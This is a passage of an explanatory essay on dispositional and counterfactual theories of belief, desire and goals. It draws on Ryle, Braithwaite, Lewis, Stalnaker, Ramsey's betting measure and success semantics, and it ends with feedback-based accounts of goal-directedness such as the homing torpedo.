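# Defining goals and beliefs by what an agent would do: dispositional and counterfactual accounts and the objections to them

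## Beliefs, goals, dispositions and counterfactual conditionals

According to dispositional theories of mind, having a belief or a goal consists in being prone to act, and on some versions also to think and feel, in certain ways under certain conditions. Suppose a woman believes that the last bus leaves at eleven. On a dispositional theory, her belief consists in facts like these: she would start looking for her coat at a quarter to eleven, she would answer "eleven" if a friend asked, and she would be surprised to see a bus pull out at midnight. She has the belief even while she is asleep and doing none of these things. Dispositional theories therefore define a person's current state by what she would do in situations that may never arise, which requires counterfactual conditionals, statements of what would happen if something were so.

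Richard Braithwaite proposed a dispositional theory in the early 1930s, Gilbert Ryle's 1949 work is often read as another, and Ruth Barcan Marcus was still defending one in 1990. Philosophers dispute whether any version succeeds. If one does, knowing what an agent believes and wants means knowing what it would do, and anyone who has watched the agent in only a few situations must infer what it would do in others.

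### Belief, desire and goal

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, without the hint of doubt or of a creed that the word often carries in everyday English. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. What a person believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, one person might doubt that New York City will exist in four hundred years, while another hopes it will and a third believes it will.

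A desire is any state of wanting something to be the case. It sounds odd to say that Nora, who would like some tea, wants a state of affairs, and some philosophers hold that she just wants tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) replies that she might own a cup of tea and never drink it, drink one in ten years, or drink one shortly. If only the last would satisfy her, she wants it to be the case that she drinks a cup of tea shortly. A dispositional account of desire needs an object of this form because it needs something for her behaviour to bring about.

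Beliefs and desires can thus have the same object, but they differ in what philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, call direction of fit. Someone who believes it is raining on a dry day is mistaken, but someone who wants rain that day is not, and if anything should change to fit the desire, it is the weather. Philosophers still disagree about what the metaphor means literally.

A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about. Many accounts treat having a goal as a kind of desire, though philosophers dispute whether wishing, craving and having a purpose are one state of mind or several. A person can wish for something that could not be her goal, such as never having been born, because nothing she does could be organised to bring it about.

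People spend little time thinking about most of what they believe and want. Harry believes plaid ties are hideous, but the thought crosses his mind only now and then. Ben wants new skates for months before he gets them, though he is usually thinking about something else. The passing thought is called an *occurrent* belief or desire, and the lasting state is called a *standing* one. Many writers call a standing belief a "dispositional belief", which can be confusing because philosophers who take beliefs to be records in memory can also use that phrase, meaning that a record stays in storage until something calls it up. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real. That makes it awkward to explain why a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter catches Nora's eye when she had not been thinking about tea. The natural explanation is that she already wanted to try new teas. Dispositional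 theories are about standing states, and on a strict version Harry's passing thought is a manifestation of his belief rather than a belief itself.

### Dispositions

Fragility is the stock example of a disposition, a property of tending to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The condition, here a blow, is the stimulus, and the response, here breaking, is the manifestation. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and two unbroken glasses can differ in how easily a knock would have broken them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts that Nelson Goodman found such properties "ethereal" compared with size and shape.

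Everyday words for dispositions seldom mention what triggers the disposition or what happens when it is triggered. "Fragile" is harder to spell out than "soluble", because a blow will break a fragile thing, but twisting or shaking may also break it, and fragile things break in different ways: a glass shatters, a cup cracks, a house of cards falls down. Philosophers therefore often replace the everyday word with an explicit phrase, such as "disposed to break in response to a blow", and then ask what that phrase means.

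The first step may not yield a single phrase. Ryle argued that some dispositions, usually called multi-track dispositions, show themselves in many different ways, each with its own stimulus. An electron's charge, for example, disposes it to undergo different forces at different distances from another charge. A long list of stimuli does not always indicate a multi-track disposition, however. Arsenic may poison people, dogs and birds, but "poisonous" refers to a different disposition in each case, depending on whom the speaker has in mind. A few metaphysicians, including E. J. Lowe, deny that any disposition is multi-track, but belief is hard to describe without assuming that some are. The woman with the bus to catch is disposed to say one thing, plan another and be surprised by a third, and no single one of these looks like *the* manifestation of her belief.

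When a blow breaks a glass, the blow and some property of the glass, presumably a feature of its microscopic structure, together cause it to break. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls that property the causal basis of the glass's fragility. A china cup and a pane of ice may be fragile on different bases. David Armstrong identified a disposition with its basis, which would make the cup's fragility and the ice's fragility different properties. Elizabeth Prior and her co-authors preferred to say that fragility is the property of having some suitable basis or other, so the cup and the ice share it.

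The obvious answer to the second step, the question of what "disposed to" means, is the simple conditional analysis. In Lewis's formulation it concerns a thing *x*, a time *t*, a stimulus *s* and a response *r*, and it runs, slightly reworded:

Something *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* would give *r* if *s* happened to it at *t*.

The conditional analysis defines a disposition by what would happen under certain conditions. A fragile thing is one that would break if struck, and an irascible man is one who would lose his temper if provoked. Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed this analysis, and Lewis remarks that everyone used to believe it.

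The words "if and only if" mean that the analysis gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so a counterexample to either claim refutes it. Suppose someone proposes that an animal is a bird if and only if it can fly. A penguin is a bird that cannot fly, so flight is not necessary, and a bat can fly but is not a bird, so flight is not sufficient. Similarly, the simple conditional analysis fails if something has the disposition although the conditional is false of it, or if the conditional is true of something that lacks the disposition. Lewis thought that there were cases of both sorts, in which something creates or removes the disposition at the moment of testing, and that one case was enough to refute the analysis. He kept the conditional as a rule of thumb, which allows for exceptions, because fragile things do mostly break when something hits them.

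### Counterfactual conditionals

The analysis is only as clear as the conditionals in it. Despite its name, a counterfactual conditional can have a true if-clause. A doctor might argue that Jones took arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would have just the symptoms he has now. Counterfactuals differ from other conditionals in that they concern what would be so under a supposition. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy, but the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false.

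Goodman pointed out in 1947 that it is hard to say which facts to hold fixed when evaluating a counterfactual. It seems true that a dry match nobody struck would have lit if someone had struck it. This assumes that there was oxygen in the room, that there was not much wind, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. We can't hold all the other facts fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light. We want to keep the facts that would still have been true if someone had struck the match, but that condition is itself a counterfactual, so the explanation is circular.

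Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, built on Frank Ramsey's suggestion about how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the if-clause to their beliefs as a supposition, change whatever else they must to stay consistent, and see whether the main clause is then true. To explain what makes a conditional true, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might have been. On his account, "If A, then C" is true if and only if C is true in the world where A is true that otherwise differs least from the actual one.

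Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, gave a closely related rule. He ranked worlds by their overall similarity to ours, calling the more similar ones closer, and allowed ties. If any A-worlds (worlds in which A is true) are possible, "if A, then C" is true when some A-world with C is closer than every A-world without C. If there are closest A-worlds, this means C holds in all of them. The two rules can give different results when worlds tie for closest. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, and the closest worlds in which someone does are divided between heads and tails. On Lewis's rule, it is false that the coin would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails. Stalnaker's 1968 theory selects a single world, so one of those claims must be true.

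Stalnaker's own example with a match shows the rule at work. Three worlds are enough:

| World | Soaked overnight? | Struck? | Lights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | no | no | no |
| Close | no | yes | yes |
| More distant | yes | yes | no |

The conditional "if someone struck this match, it would light" is true if the match lights in the closest world where someone strikes it. That world is the second row, where the match does light, so the conditional is true. The conditional "if someone soaked this match overnight and then struck it, it would light" has to be evaluated in the third row, because the match in the second row is dry. The match doesn't light in the third row, so this conditional is false. "If A, then C" can therefore be true while "if A and B, then C" is false, without contradiction, because adding B can change which world is closest. Adding a further condition can reverse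 the answer again. For example, an Olympic athlete would win a race, but she would lose it if she had a broken leg, and she would win if she had a broken leg and all her competitors were snails.

The older strict conditional analysis does not allow this. It says that "if A, then C" is true only if C holds in *every* world, within some range, where A is true, and whatever holds in every case of striking a match also holds in every case of striking one after soaking it. Its modern defenders reply that mentioning the broken leg widens the range of worlds under discussion, so the two sentences are judged against different ranges. They have some evidence in the linguist Irene Heim's observation that, once the athlete's broken leg has been mentioned, it sounds wrong to add that if she were an Olympic athlete she would win. The debate is live, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's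 *Counterfactuals* (2019), but it makes less difference to predicting behaviour than one might expect, because on either theory, learning what someone would do in ordinary conditions does not settle what she would do if an unusual condition were added.

Lewis's account is weakest in its reliance on similarity between worlds. Kit Fine asked what would have happened if Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles. Presumably there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which the button fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so if "similar" is read naively, the conditional is false. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity. Large breaches of natural law count most against a world, and rough resemblance in later events counts for little or nothing. Critics have found cases that this ranking gets wrong as well. Which counterfactuals we accept also depends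 on context. Quine noted that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, we could say he would have used the atom bomb, if we have his ruthlessness in mind, or catapults, if we are thinking about what he knew. Lewis did not mind this looseness in counterfactuals themselves, since he already thought them vague, but any definition of belief or desire in terms of counterfactuals inherits it.

### Evidence and constitution

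Dispositionalists and their critics agree that behaviour is *evidence* of belief. A man who takes an umbrella probably thinks it will rain. Dispositionalists also claim that believing *consists in* being disposed to behave (and perhaps think and feel) in the right ways. The two claims are easy to confuse. A fever is evidence of an infection, but a patient can have a fever without an infection. A closed figure with three straight sides, however, must be a triangle, because having three such sides is what being a triangle consists in.

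The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a story to distinguish the claim that behaviour is only evidence of belief from the claim that believing consists in having certain dispositions. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution, steps out of a spacecraft and settles into American life as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. His behaviour and dispositions are normal by human standards. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points and that tax returns are usually due on April 15. Scientists then look inside his head and find nothing like human representations, perhaps not even a brain. If his behaviour was only evidence of belief, they may have discovered that he never believed anything about football. If believing consists in the dispositions, they have discovered only that his have an unusual causal basis, much as the fragility of ice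 has a different basis from that of china.

Many people's first reaction is to credit Rudolfo with beliefs. This gives dispositionalism some support, but not strong support, because the case is so remote. Someone may doubt that a creature could behave in all these ways without inner representations. Dispositionalists can grant the doubt and still say that representations matter to belief only because, and only so far as, they sustain the pattern of behaviour. The story stipulates all of Rudolfo's dispositions, but his neighbours have seen only some of what he has actually done. Even if dispositionalism is true, they must still treat his conduct as evidence of how he would behave in situations they have not seen.

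Representationalists are the philosophers most likely to dispute the verdict on Rudolfo. They hold that believing or desiring requires an inner representation that plays the right role, and Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an innate "language of thought". Most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the core of this view. Dispositionalists think inner structure matters only insofar as it maintains the dispositions.

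Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also focus on patterns of behaviour, but from the standpoint of someone interpreting them. On their view, an agent has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of what it does. For example, if Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on supplies, saying she believes a hurricane may be coming reveals a pattern that a purely physical description would leave out.

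Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Their verdict on Rudolfo depends on whether something in him is caused by what he sees and hears, and causes what he does, in the same way as a belief. This view overlaps with the others. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and a dispositionalist can be seen as a functionalist who defines a belief by its effects alone. Ryle is an exception, because he did not think that a disposition causes the behaviour that manifests it.

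## Believing something as acting as though it were true

On the simplest dispositional definition of belief, someone believes a proposition *p* if and only if she is disposed to assent when somebody puts *p* to her. The woman with the bus to catch would say yes if a friend asked whether the last one leaves at eleven, and on this definition her belief consists in that disposition to say yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attaches conditions to the test: she must understand the language, want to reveal her true opinion and be physically able to answer.

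Assent alone is a poor guide to belief. Defining belief as assent leaves animals and babies without beliefs, because they cannot assent to anything. People also sometimes assent to things that their conduct contradicts. H. H. Price, in his Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, describes a man who says that nobody can do a good day's work without a good night's sleep, but who repeatedly plays bridge until half past one before a heavy day. We are inclined to say that he doesn't really believe it. He need not be lying, since he may say the same thing to himself.

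### From assent to action

Braithwaite's 1932 definition of belief covers conduct of every kind. As Engel (2005) puts it in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, someone believes that *p* when she is disposed to act as if *p* were true. Braithwaite also required that she sometimes have *p* in mind. Price saw a need for this requirement because people acted for centuries as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, but nobody could have believed it before the concept of a vitamin existed.

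Marcus dropped that requirement because it ties belief to language and so rules out unconscious beliefs and the beliefs of creatures that do not speak. On her account, a believer is disposed to act, in speech or otherwise, as though a certain state of affairs obtained, whether or not she could put it into words. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) applies this account to psychiatry and replaces the question of whether delusions are beliefs with the question of whether a patient genuinely believes what she says.

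Ryle's example of thin ice shows how varied the actions can be. As Engel retells it, a man who believes that the ice on a lake is thin may keep off it, warn children away or gesture at them from the bank. If he wants his worst enemy dead, he may advise the enemy to walk across. These actions have no bodily movement in common, and Ryle concluded that a belief is an open-ended set of dispositions.

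Braithwaite traced his definition to Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". Hume, by contrast, had taken belief to be a special vividness in an idea. Charles Sanders Peirce learned of Bain's definition at the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group, and later called pragmatism scarcely more than a corollary of it. Peirce held that a belief is a habit, which concerns what a person *would* do, so a list of past actions can't fully describe it. He added in 1904 that the habit brings the results a person wants only if the belief is true.

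The phrase "as if *p* were true" is ambiguous. If it means "as someone who believes *p* would act", the definition is circular. If it means "as would be appropriate if *p* were true", Price offers a counterexample: the belief that Vladivostok is a large town. Many people who believe this would be doing exactly what they are doing now if Vladivostok were a tiny village, because its size doesn't affect anything they do.

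Even in situations where *p* matters, someone who believes *p* may not act as though it were true. Price imagines a man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous but eats one at breakfast because he mistakes it for a mushroom. How people act also depends on their purposes. If a man says that coal gas explodes when mixed with air, then smells something odd in his cellar and lights a match, he seems not to have believed what he said. But he may have wanted to blow up the house for the insurance money. Braithwaite had anticipated such cases and included the agent's "needs" in his account.

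Price's repair, based on some remarks of Ramsey's, is to say that a person who believes *p* is disposed to use it as a premise when working out what to do. Someone who believes that the afternoon bus will be crowded may arrive early, cycle, look for a lift or set off on foot. These actions share a premise, as do the things Ryle's man does about the ice. But using a premise is something a person does in thought, so the definition is no longer only about behaviour.

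A still stronger definition requires both action and assent. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, distinguishes behavioural belief, a disposition to act as if *p*, from judgmental belief, which also requires a disposition to judge that *p*, sincerely and with understanding. Other philosophers, now called liberal dispositionalists, add dispositions to think and feel. The bridge player fails the test for judgmental belief because of his late nights, and a dog fails it because it cannot judge anything in words.

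### Ramsey's chicken and success semantics

So far the definitions have taken it for granted that we can tell which proposition a person is acting on. Ramsey suggested how behaviour might settle this. In his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore, he observed that we can credit a chicken with the belief that a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, and mean only that it leaves such caterpillars alone after some unpleasant experiences. Engel sets out what is at stake for the chicken:

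| | Caterpillar is poisonous | Caterpillar is edible |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken eats it | upset stomach | good dinner |
| Chicken leaves it | no upset stomach | missed dinner |

Ramsey proposed that any actions that are useful if and only if *p* might count as a belief that *p*. The belief is then true exactly when the actions are useful. For example, a chicken that leaves a caterpillar uneaten might count as believing that the caterpillar is poisonous, because leaving it is useful if it is poisonous, and otherwise the chicken misses a meal.

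He did not extend this to all beliefs. He wrote mainly about beliefs that people express in words or other symbols, which he took to involve words together with a feeling of belief. Even for these, he thought that a belief's causes and especially its effects are what matter. He also noted that believing *p* has no single effect on action, and may have none except in particular circumstances.

Later philosophers did extend it, under the name "success semantics". Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes the standard definition, which J. T. Whyte gave in 1990. Slightly reworded, it is:

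A belief and a desire would together cause an action. The belief's truth-condition is whatever guarantees that this action will fulfil the desire, whichever desire it is.

The words "for any desire" are essential. If a woman believes that the afternoon will be dry, she will leave her umbrella behind if she wants a walk, and hang her washing outside if she wants dry sheets. Dry weather makes both actions succeed even though their aims differ, so her belief is about dry weather. For the same reason, a belief can be useful without being true. A soldier's false belief that he will not be hurt may help him fight, but if it also led him to leave his armour behind, that action would fail.

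Whyte's definition is about what beliefs mean, and it does not define truth as usefulness. Ramsey himself held that saying it is true that Caesar was murdered is just saying that Caesar was murdered.

An obvious difficulty is that people act on several beliefs at once. In an example of Nanay's, someone who goes to fetch cookies relies on beliefs about where they are kept, which room the cupboard is in, and which floor to look on. If she comes back with nothing, the failure could be due to any of these beliefs. The usual reply treats the problem like a set of simultaneous equations. The belief about the cookies also guides other actions, in combination with other beliefs, and its truth-condition is whatever contributes to success in all of them.

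Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that an action can fail even if every belief behind it is true, because the agent may not know something relevant. Suppose a man reaches for a glass of water and cannot lift it because someone has glued it to the table. He is right about where the glass is and what is in it, but he has no belief about glue. John Perry made a similar point about gravity. On earth, the man does not seem to need a belief about gravity to drink, but on the moon the water might fly into his face.

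Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this is the man's false belief. Nanay thinks this answer fails whichever way we understand the extra belief. If it is whatever a person needs to believe in order to act, it is too weak, because people often try things they think only have a chance of working, and being right about the chance does not guarantee success. If it is instead whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, it guarantees success by definition, and the theory becomes empty.

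Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, reply to Brandom and Perry by comparing action with perception. When I see that it is raining, I am in a position to know that my eyes are working, even if I did not check them first and never think about it. Similarly, a man who lifts a glass is in a position to know that nothing was holding it down. His knowledge is implicit, in the sense that his experience of acting would justify the belief if he formed it. He does not need to go through a list of possible obstacles before he drinks, so the theory does not have to attribute beliefs about glue and gravity to him.

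This works well for actions that succeed, but in Brandom's example the action fails. A man who cannot lift the glass does not learn that it was free to move. To trace his failure to a false belief, Dokic and Engel must count as a belief something he would have come to believe if the question had come up. Dispositionalists may be happy to do so, since a man who reaches for a glass without testing it is acting as though it were free to move. However, Nanay points out that not believing there is an obstacle differs from believing there is none, and the man's reaching for the glass is consistent with either. Nanay's own account is closer to Ramsey's modest proposal. He uses success to explain only the simple mental states that directly guide action, and leaves the content of other beliefs to a different theory.

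### Stalnaker's paired definitions

Ramsey could take the chicken's desires for granted, because chickens like food and do not like being ill. People want many different things, and Stalnaker defined belief and desire together in his 1984 book *Inquiry*. Jason Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, quotes the two definitions, which run as follows with only slight rewording:

- An agent desires that *p* if and only if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make *p* true in a world where its beliefs, whatever they are, were true.
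- An agent believes that *p* if and only if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, whatever they are, in a world where *p* and its other beliefs were true.

Consider Mina, who is about to walk home. She knows that umbrellas keep off rain, and she would rather not carry one for nothing.

| Mina believes | Mina wants | Mina's umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| it will rain | to stay dry | she takes it |
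| it will not rain | to stay dry | she leaves it |
| it will rain | to get wet | she leaves it |

In the first row, Mina takes the umbrella. Given that she wants to stay dry, this would satisfy her in a world where it rained but would be useless in a world where it didn't, so her action fits the definition of believing that it will rain. Given that she believes it will rain, taking the umbrella would tend to keep her dry in a world where her beliefs were true, so it also fits the definition of wanting to stay dry. Whether or not it actually rains, she wanted to stay dry and believed that it would rain.

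In the second row, only the belief changes. In a world without rain, Mina can stay dry without an umbrella, so she leaves it at home. In the third row, only the desire changes. Mina again expects rain, but she wants to dance in it, and an umbrella would be in her way.

She does the same thing in the second and third rows, so an observer who sees her leave without the umbrella cannot tell which row describes her. But her other dispositions differ. If it began to pour, she would run for a doorway if she wanted to stay dry, or stay in the street if she wanted to get wet. Stalnaker's definitions cover everything she is disposed to do, including what she would do in a downpour that never happens.

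The definitions also handle some of the cases that caused problems for Braithwaite's. The man who ate the toadstool wanted a good breakfast. In a world where toadstools were poisonous and his other beliefs were true, the thing on his plate would have been a mushroom, and eating it would have given him what he wanted. So what he did is consistent with his believing that toadstools are poisonous. Another of Price's examples is King Canute, who ordered the tide back to show his courtiers that he did not rule the sea. He seemed to act as if he did rule it. But in a world where the sea obeyed him, his order would have proved the courtiers right, which he wanted to avoid.

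Each definition mentions the other attitude, which critics say makes the pair circular. Stalnaker's account also requires that, under optimal conditions, a person believes that *p* only if *p* is true, and believes it because of *p* or something that entails *p*. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in much the same way. Mina's state is thus a belief about rain partly because of what it leads her to do and partly because, under optimal conditions, coming rain causes it.

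Stalnaker's account has the surprising consequence that everyone believes every mathematical truth. Pettit explains why by considering all of an agent's beliefs at once. On this account, an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world where its behaviour would best satisfy its desires. Since 3 × 17 = 51 is true in every possible world, everyone believes it, including people who cannot multiply. Everyone also believes whatever follows from their beliefs, even when the proof is very long.

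Stalnaker accepted that necessarily equivalent propositions are identical because he thought his account of belief independently supported this. He tried to explain the apparent counterexamples by how people use sentences, but Stanley was not convinced by what Stalnaker said about mathematics. Marcus accepted a related conclusion, that nobody can believe something impossible, although a person can have two beliefs that cannot both be true. Pettit's judgmental belief avoids the result about arithmetic, since a child who has not learned to multiply is not disposed to judge that 3 × 17 = 51, but it again makes what the child would say relevant to what the child believes.

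### Degrees of belief

How confident people are of something affects what they do. Suppose Mina rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting soaked at 4. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected nuisance of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 1 for taking it. She takes it, and so acts as though it were going to rain, although she thinks it probably won't. She would take it at any chance above 25 per cent, so taking it shows only that her degree of belief in rain is above 0.25.

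A bet can give a more exact answer. Ramsey made choices of this kind the basis for measuring belief in "Truth and Probability", an essay that he wrote in 1926 but did not publish, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. Engel's example is of someone who is ready to bet at three to one that it will not rain tomorrow. Let *d* be his degree of belief that it will stay dry. He stakes £3 to win £1, so his expected gain in pounds is:

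*d* × 1 − (1 − *d*) × 3 = 4*d* − 3

The bet's expected value is zero when *d* = 3/4. If these are the worst odds he would accept, his degree of belief is 0.75. In general, someone who would stake at most *a* to win *b* has a degree of belief of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The odds must be the worst he would accept, because a man who is almost certain of dry weather would also take the bet at three to one.

The calculation assumes that each pound is worth the same to him. Suppose instead that he has only £3 and needs it to get home, so that losing it would be nine times as bad as winning £1 would be good. He breaks even when *d* = 9 × (1 − *d*), which gives *d* = 0.9. An observer who looked only at the money would put his degree of belief at 0.75. The same observer might overestimate the degree of belief of a man who enjoys gambling.

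Ramsey's solution was to measure values and beliefs together. He began with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, for instance that a certain coin will land heads. If the person prefers one prize to another, but does not mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails, then his degree of belief in heads is one half. The coin can now measure how much he values things. If he is indifferent between having *A* for certain and tossing the coin for *B* or *C*, then *A* lies halfway between them in value. More choices of this sort produce a scale. Finally, suppose he is indifferent between having *A* for certain and a gamble that gives him *B* if *q* is true and *C* if it is false. Then:

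degree of belief in *q* = (value of *A* − value of *C*) / (value of *B* − value of *C*)

In the bet on dry weather, *A* is keeping £3, *B* is ending up with £4 and *C* is ending up with nothing. If each extra pound is worth the same to him, the result is 3/4. If the three outcomes are worth 9, 10 and 0 to him, the result is 9/10.

The method still assumes that his choices are consistent. If he would risk £3 to win £1 on dry weather, and would do the same on rain, the formula gives him a degree of belief of 0.75 in each, although the two should add up to 1. He would lose £3 on one bet and win £1 on the other, so anyone who took both bets against him would be sure to gain £2. In practice, as Ramsey recognised, offering someone a bet may also change the opinion it is supposed to measure.

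Degrees of belief cannot simply replace full belief in success semantics. Dokic and Engel imagine someone who thinks there is an even chance of rain and stays home to avoid a wet picnic. Her action succeeds whether or not it rains, so its success does not show that her belief was about rain. They conclude that what a belief is about depends on the actions it would lead to if the believer held it fully, and that a belief can have a degree only if its content is already settled.

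## Having a goal as being disposed to bring it about

"The primitive sign of wanting," Elizabeth Anscombe wrote, "is trying to get." If Janet goes to a shop and asks for a yellow mango, she presumably wants one. But she might also get a craving when there are no mangoes in the house and not feel like going out. She wants a mango without trying to get one, so wanting can't just be trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the obvious repair, which replaces trying with a disposition:

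An organism desires that *p* if and only if it is disposed to act so as to bring about *p*.

Janet meets this condition because she would get a mango if it were less trouble. On this theory, her pleasure at the thought of mangoes usually accompanies her desire but is not part of it. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, describes the view that desires are dispositions of this kind as the default among philosophers. The view's main attraction is that it easily explains why desires move people to act. It also allows for animals to have desires.

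### Stutters and double faults

The simple definition counts too many things as desires. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to bring it about that she stutters, so the definition implies that she wants to stutter, when she may want very much to stop. Her stutter differs from Janet's craving in that it does not follow her beliefs about how to produce it. If she thought a certain word would make her stutter, she might well avoid the word, whereas Janet goes wherever she thinks the mangoes are. A more careful version, which Michael Smith defended in 1987 and 1994, uses this difference:

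An organism desires that *p* if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring about *p*.

If Janet wants a mango, she will look in the fridge if she thinks there is one there, or ask a friend if she thinks the friend has one. If she is wrong, she will look in the wrong place, but she will still be looking for a mango. Stalnaker's definition of desire also makes what an agent does depend on what it believes. Pineda-Oliva would loosen both accounts by letting perception and memory guide action as well as belief, since a dog that sees its dinner may not need a belief about where it is.

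Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to the careful version in 1986. A tennis player believes that if he serves in a certain way he will double-fault, which loses him the point. This belief makes him nervous, and his nervousness makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, even though he dreads double-faulting.

The word "whatever" partly protects the definition. A player who wanted to double-fault would be equally ready to hit the ball into the net or over the fence, while the nervous player has no tendency to do either. But we can imagine a player so nervous that he commits any fault he thinks of. He would fully meet the definition without wanting to lose the point.

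Ruth Millikan (1984) and David Papineau (1987) avoid the problem by defining desires as states whose *function* is to produce action. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Similarly, the player's belief about his serve may cause a double fault, but causing double faults is not the function of such beliefs. Janet's desire for a mango does have the function of getting her one, even if something in her prevents it.

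Appealing to biological function handles the tennis player case but creates a problem for dispositionalism. On the usual account, a biological function depends on history. For example, hearts have the function of pumping because natural selection favoured them for pumping. Two creatures that would do the same things in every situation could then want different things because their histories differ.

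### Desires without actions, and actions without desires

Other counterexamples suggest that the definitions leave out genuine desires. People seem able to want things that no action could bring about, such as never having been born, or pi being a ratio of two whole numbers. A milder case is wanting the temperature to drop during a heatwave. Pineda-Oliva replies that someone who wants cooler weather would try to bring it about if she came to believe she could. This is plausible for the weather, but it is less plausible that a man's wish never to have been born consists in what he would do if he believed he could change the past.

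Defenders of the definitions can say that these attitudes are wishes and not desires. That seems right for the pi example, but less so for grief. *Whimsical Desires* distinguishes whimsical desires from helpless ones, such as a bereaved person's desire to have the dead person back while knowing that nothing can be done. It would be strange for a theory of desire to leave this out, since few desires are stronger. It is easier to justify leaving it out of a theory of *goals*, since nothing a widow does is directed at bringing her husband back.

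Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, argues that the definition can handle cases where acting on a desire seems to prevent its fulfilment. In one case, a mother wants her daughter to pass her exams without help. If wanting this means being disposed to bring it about, it seems that the mother must be disposed to step in, which would prevent what she wants. But she knows that writing her daughter's essays would not produce a pass without help, so the definition gives us no reason to expect her to write them, though it does give us reason to expect her to turn down a friend who offers to leak the questions.

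A stricter case is a candidate who wants a committee to choose him without his doing anything, so any action would prevent what he wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall holds that such desires still involve a disposition to act, though moderately reasonable people are unlikely to act on it.

Another objection is that states other than desires also fit the definitions. Suppose a father goes to a meeting at his son's school because he judges that it would be good to go, although going does not appeal to him at all. He is disposed to do whatever he believes will get him there, so on Smith's definition he wants to go. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that judging something good and desiring it are very different states, and that either can move a person to act. Function-based theories face the same objection, because producing action may be part of the function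 of such judgements too.

One reply is that no belief can move anyone by itself, even a belief about what is good. This reply needs support from a general theory of belief, which several philosophers think they have. Another reply draws on David Lewis's argument against the idea that a rational person's desire for something simply matches her belief that it is good. He derived inconsistencies from this idea within standard decision theory, because new evidence changes rational beliefs and rational desires differently. Other philosophers have since tried to restate the idea to avoid the inconsistencies.

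Pineda-Oliva offers a simpler way to tell the two states apart. If a woman wants to talk to her boss about a pay rise, she loses that desire once she has done so, but she can still think it was a good thing to do. He uses this against philosophers who hold that desiring something *is* its seeming good. The example also suggests that the father's judgement gives him a disposition to get to the meeting, and that this disposition is his desire. After the meeting, he has lost the desire but still has the judgement.

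McDowell and Scanlon could answer that a disposition should not be called a "desire" if the agent feels no pull toward the outcome. Some action theorists concede this and also require a disposition to take pleasure in the outcome, which makes them liberal dispositionalists. But both sides can agree that getting to the meeting is the father's goal, since he will take another road if the first is closed.

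### Goals without minds

Smith's definition applies only to things with beliefs, but a torpedo that follows a ship also seems to have a goal in some sense. Several scientists and philosophers tried to define that sense in the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock's movement is orderly but is not directed to any final condition. A gun can serve a shooter's purpose without having its own. A target-seeking torpedo has its own purpose because signals from the target correct its course whenever it strays, an arrangement engineers call negative feedback.

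Rosenblueth and his co-authors conceded that the words "may be interpreted" were vague. Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel then looked for something more exact. Their accounts differ in detail, but they share two ideas, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines roughly as follows:

- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if and only if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different routes.
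- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if and only if, when something within a certain range disturbs it, it compensates and stays on course for the outcome.

A disturbance here is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020) illustrates persistence with a homing torpedo that veers towards the noise of passing whales and then returns to its path towards the ship.

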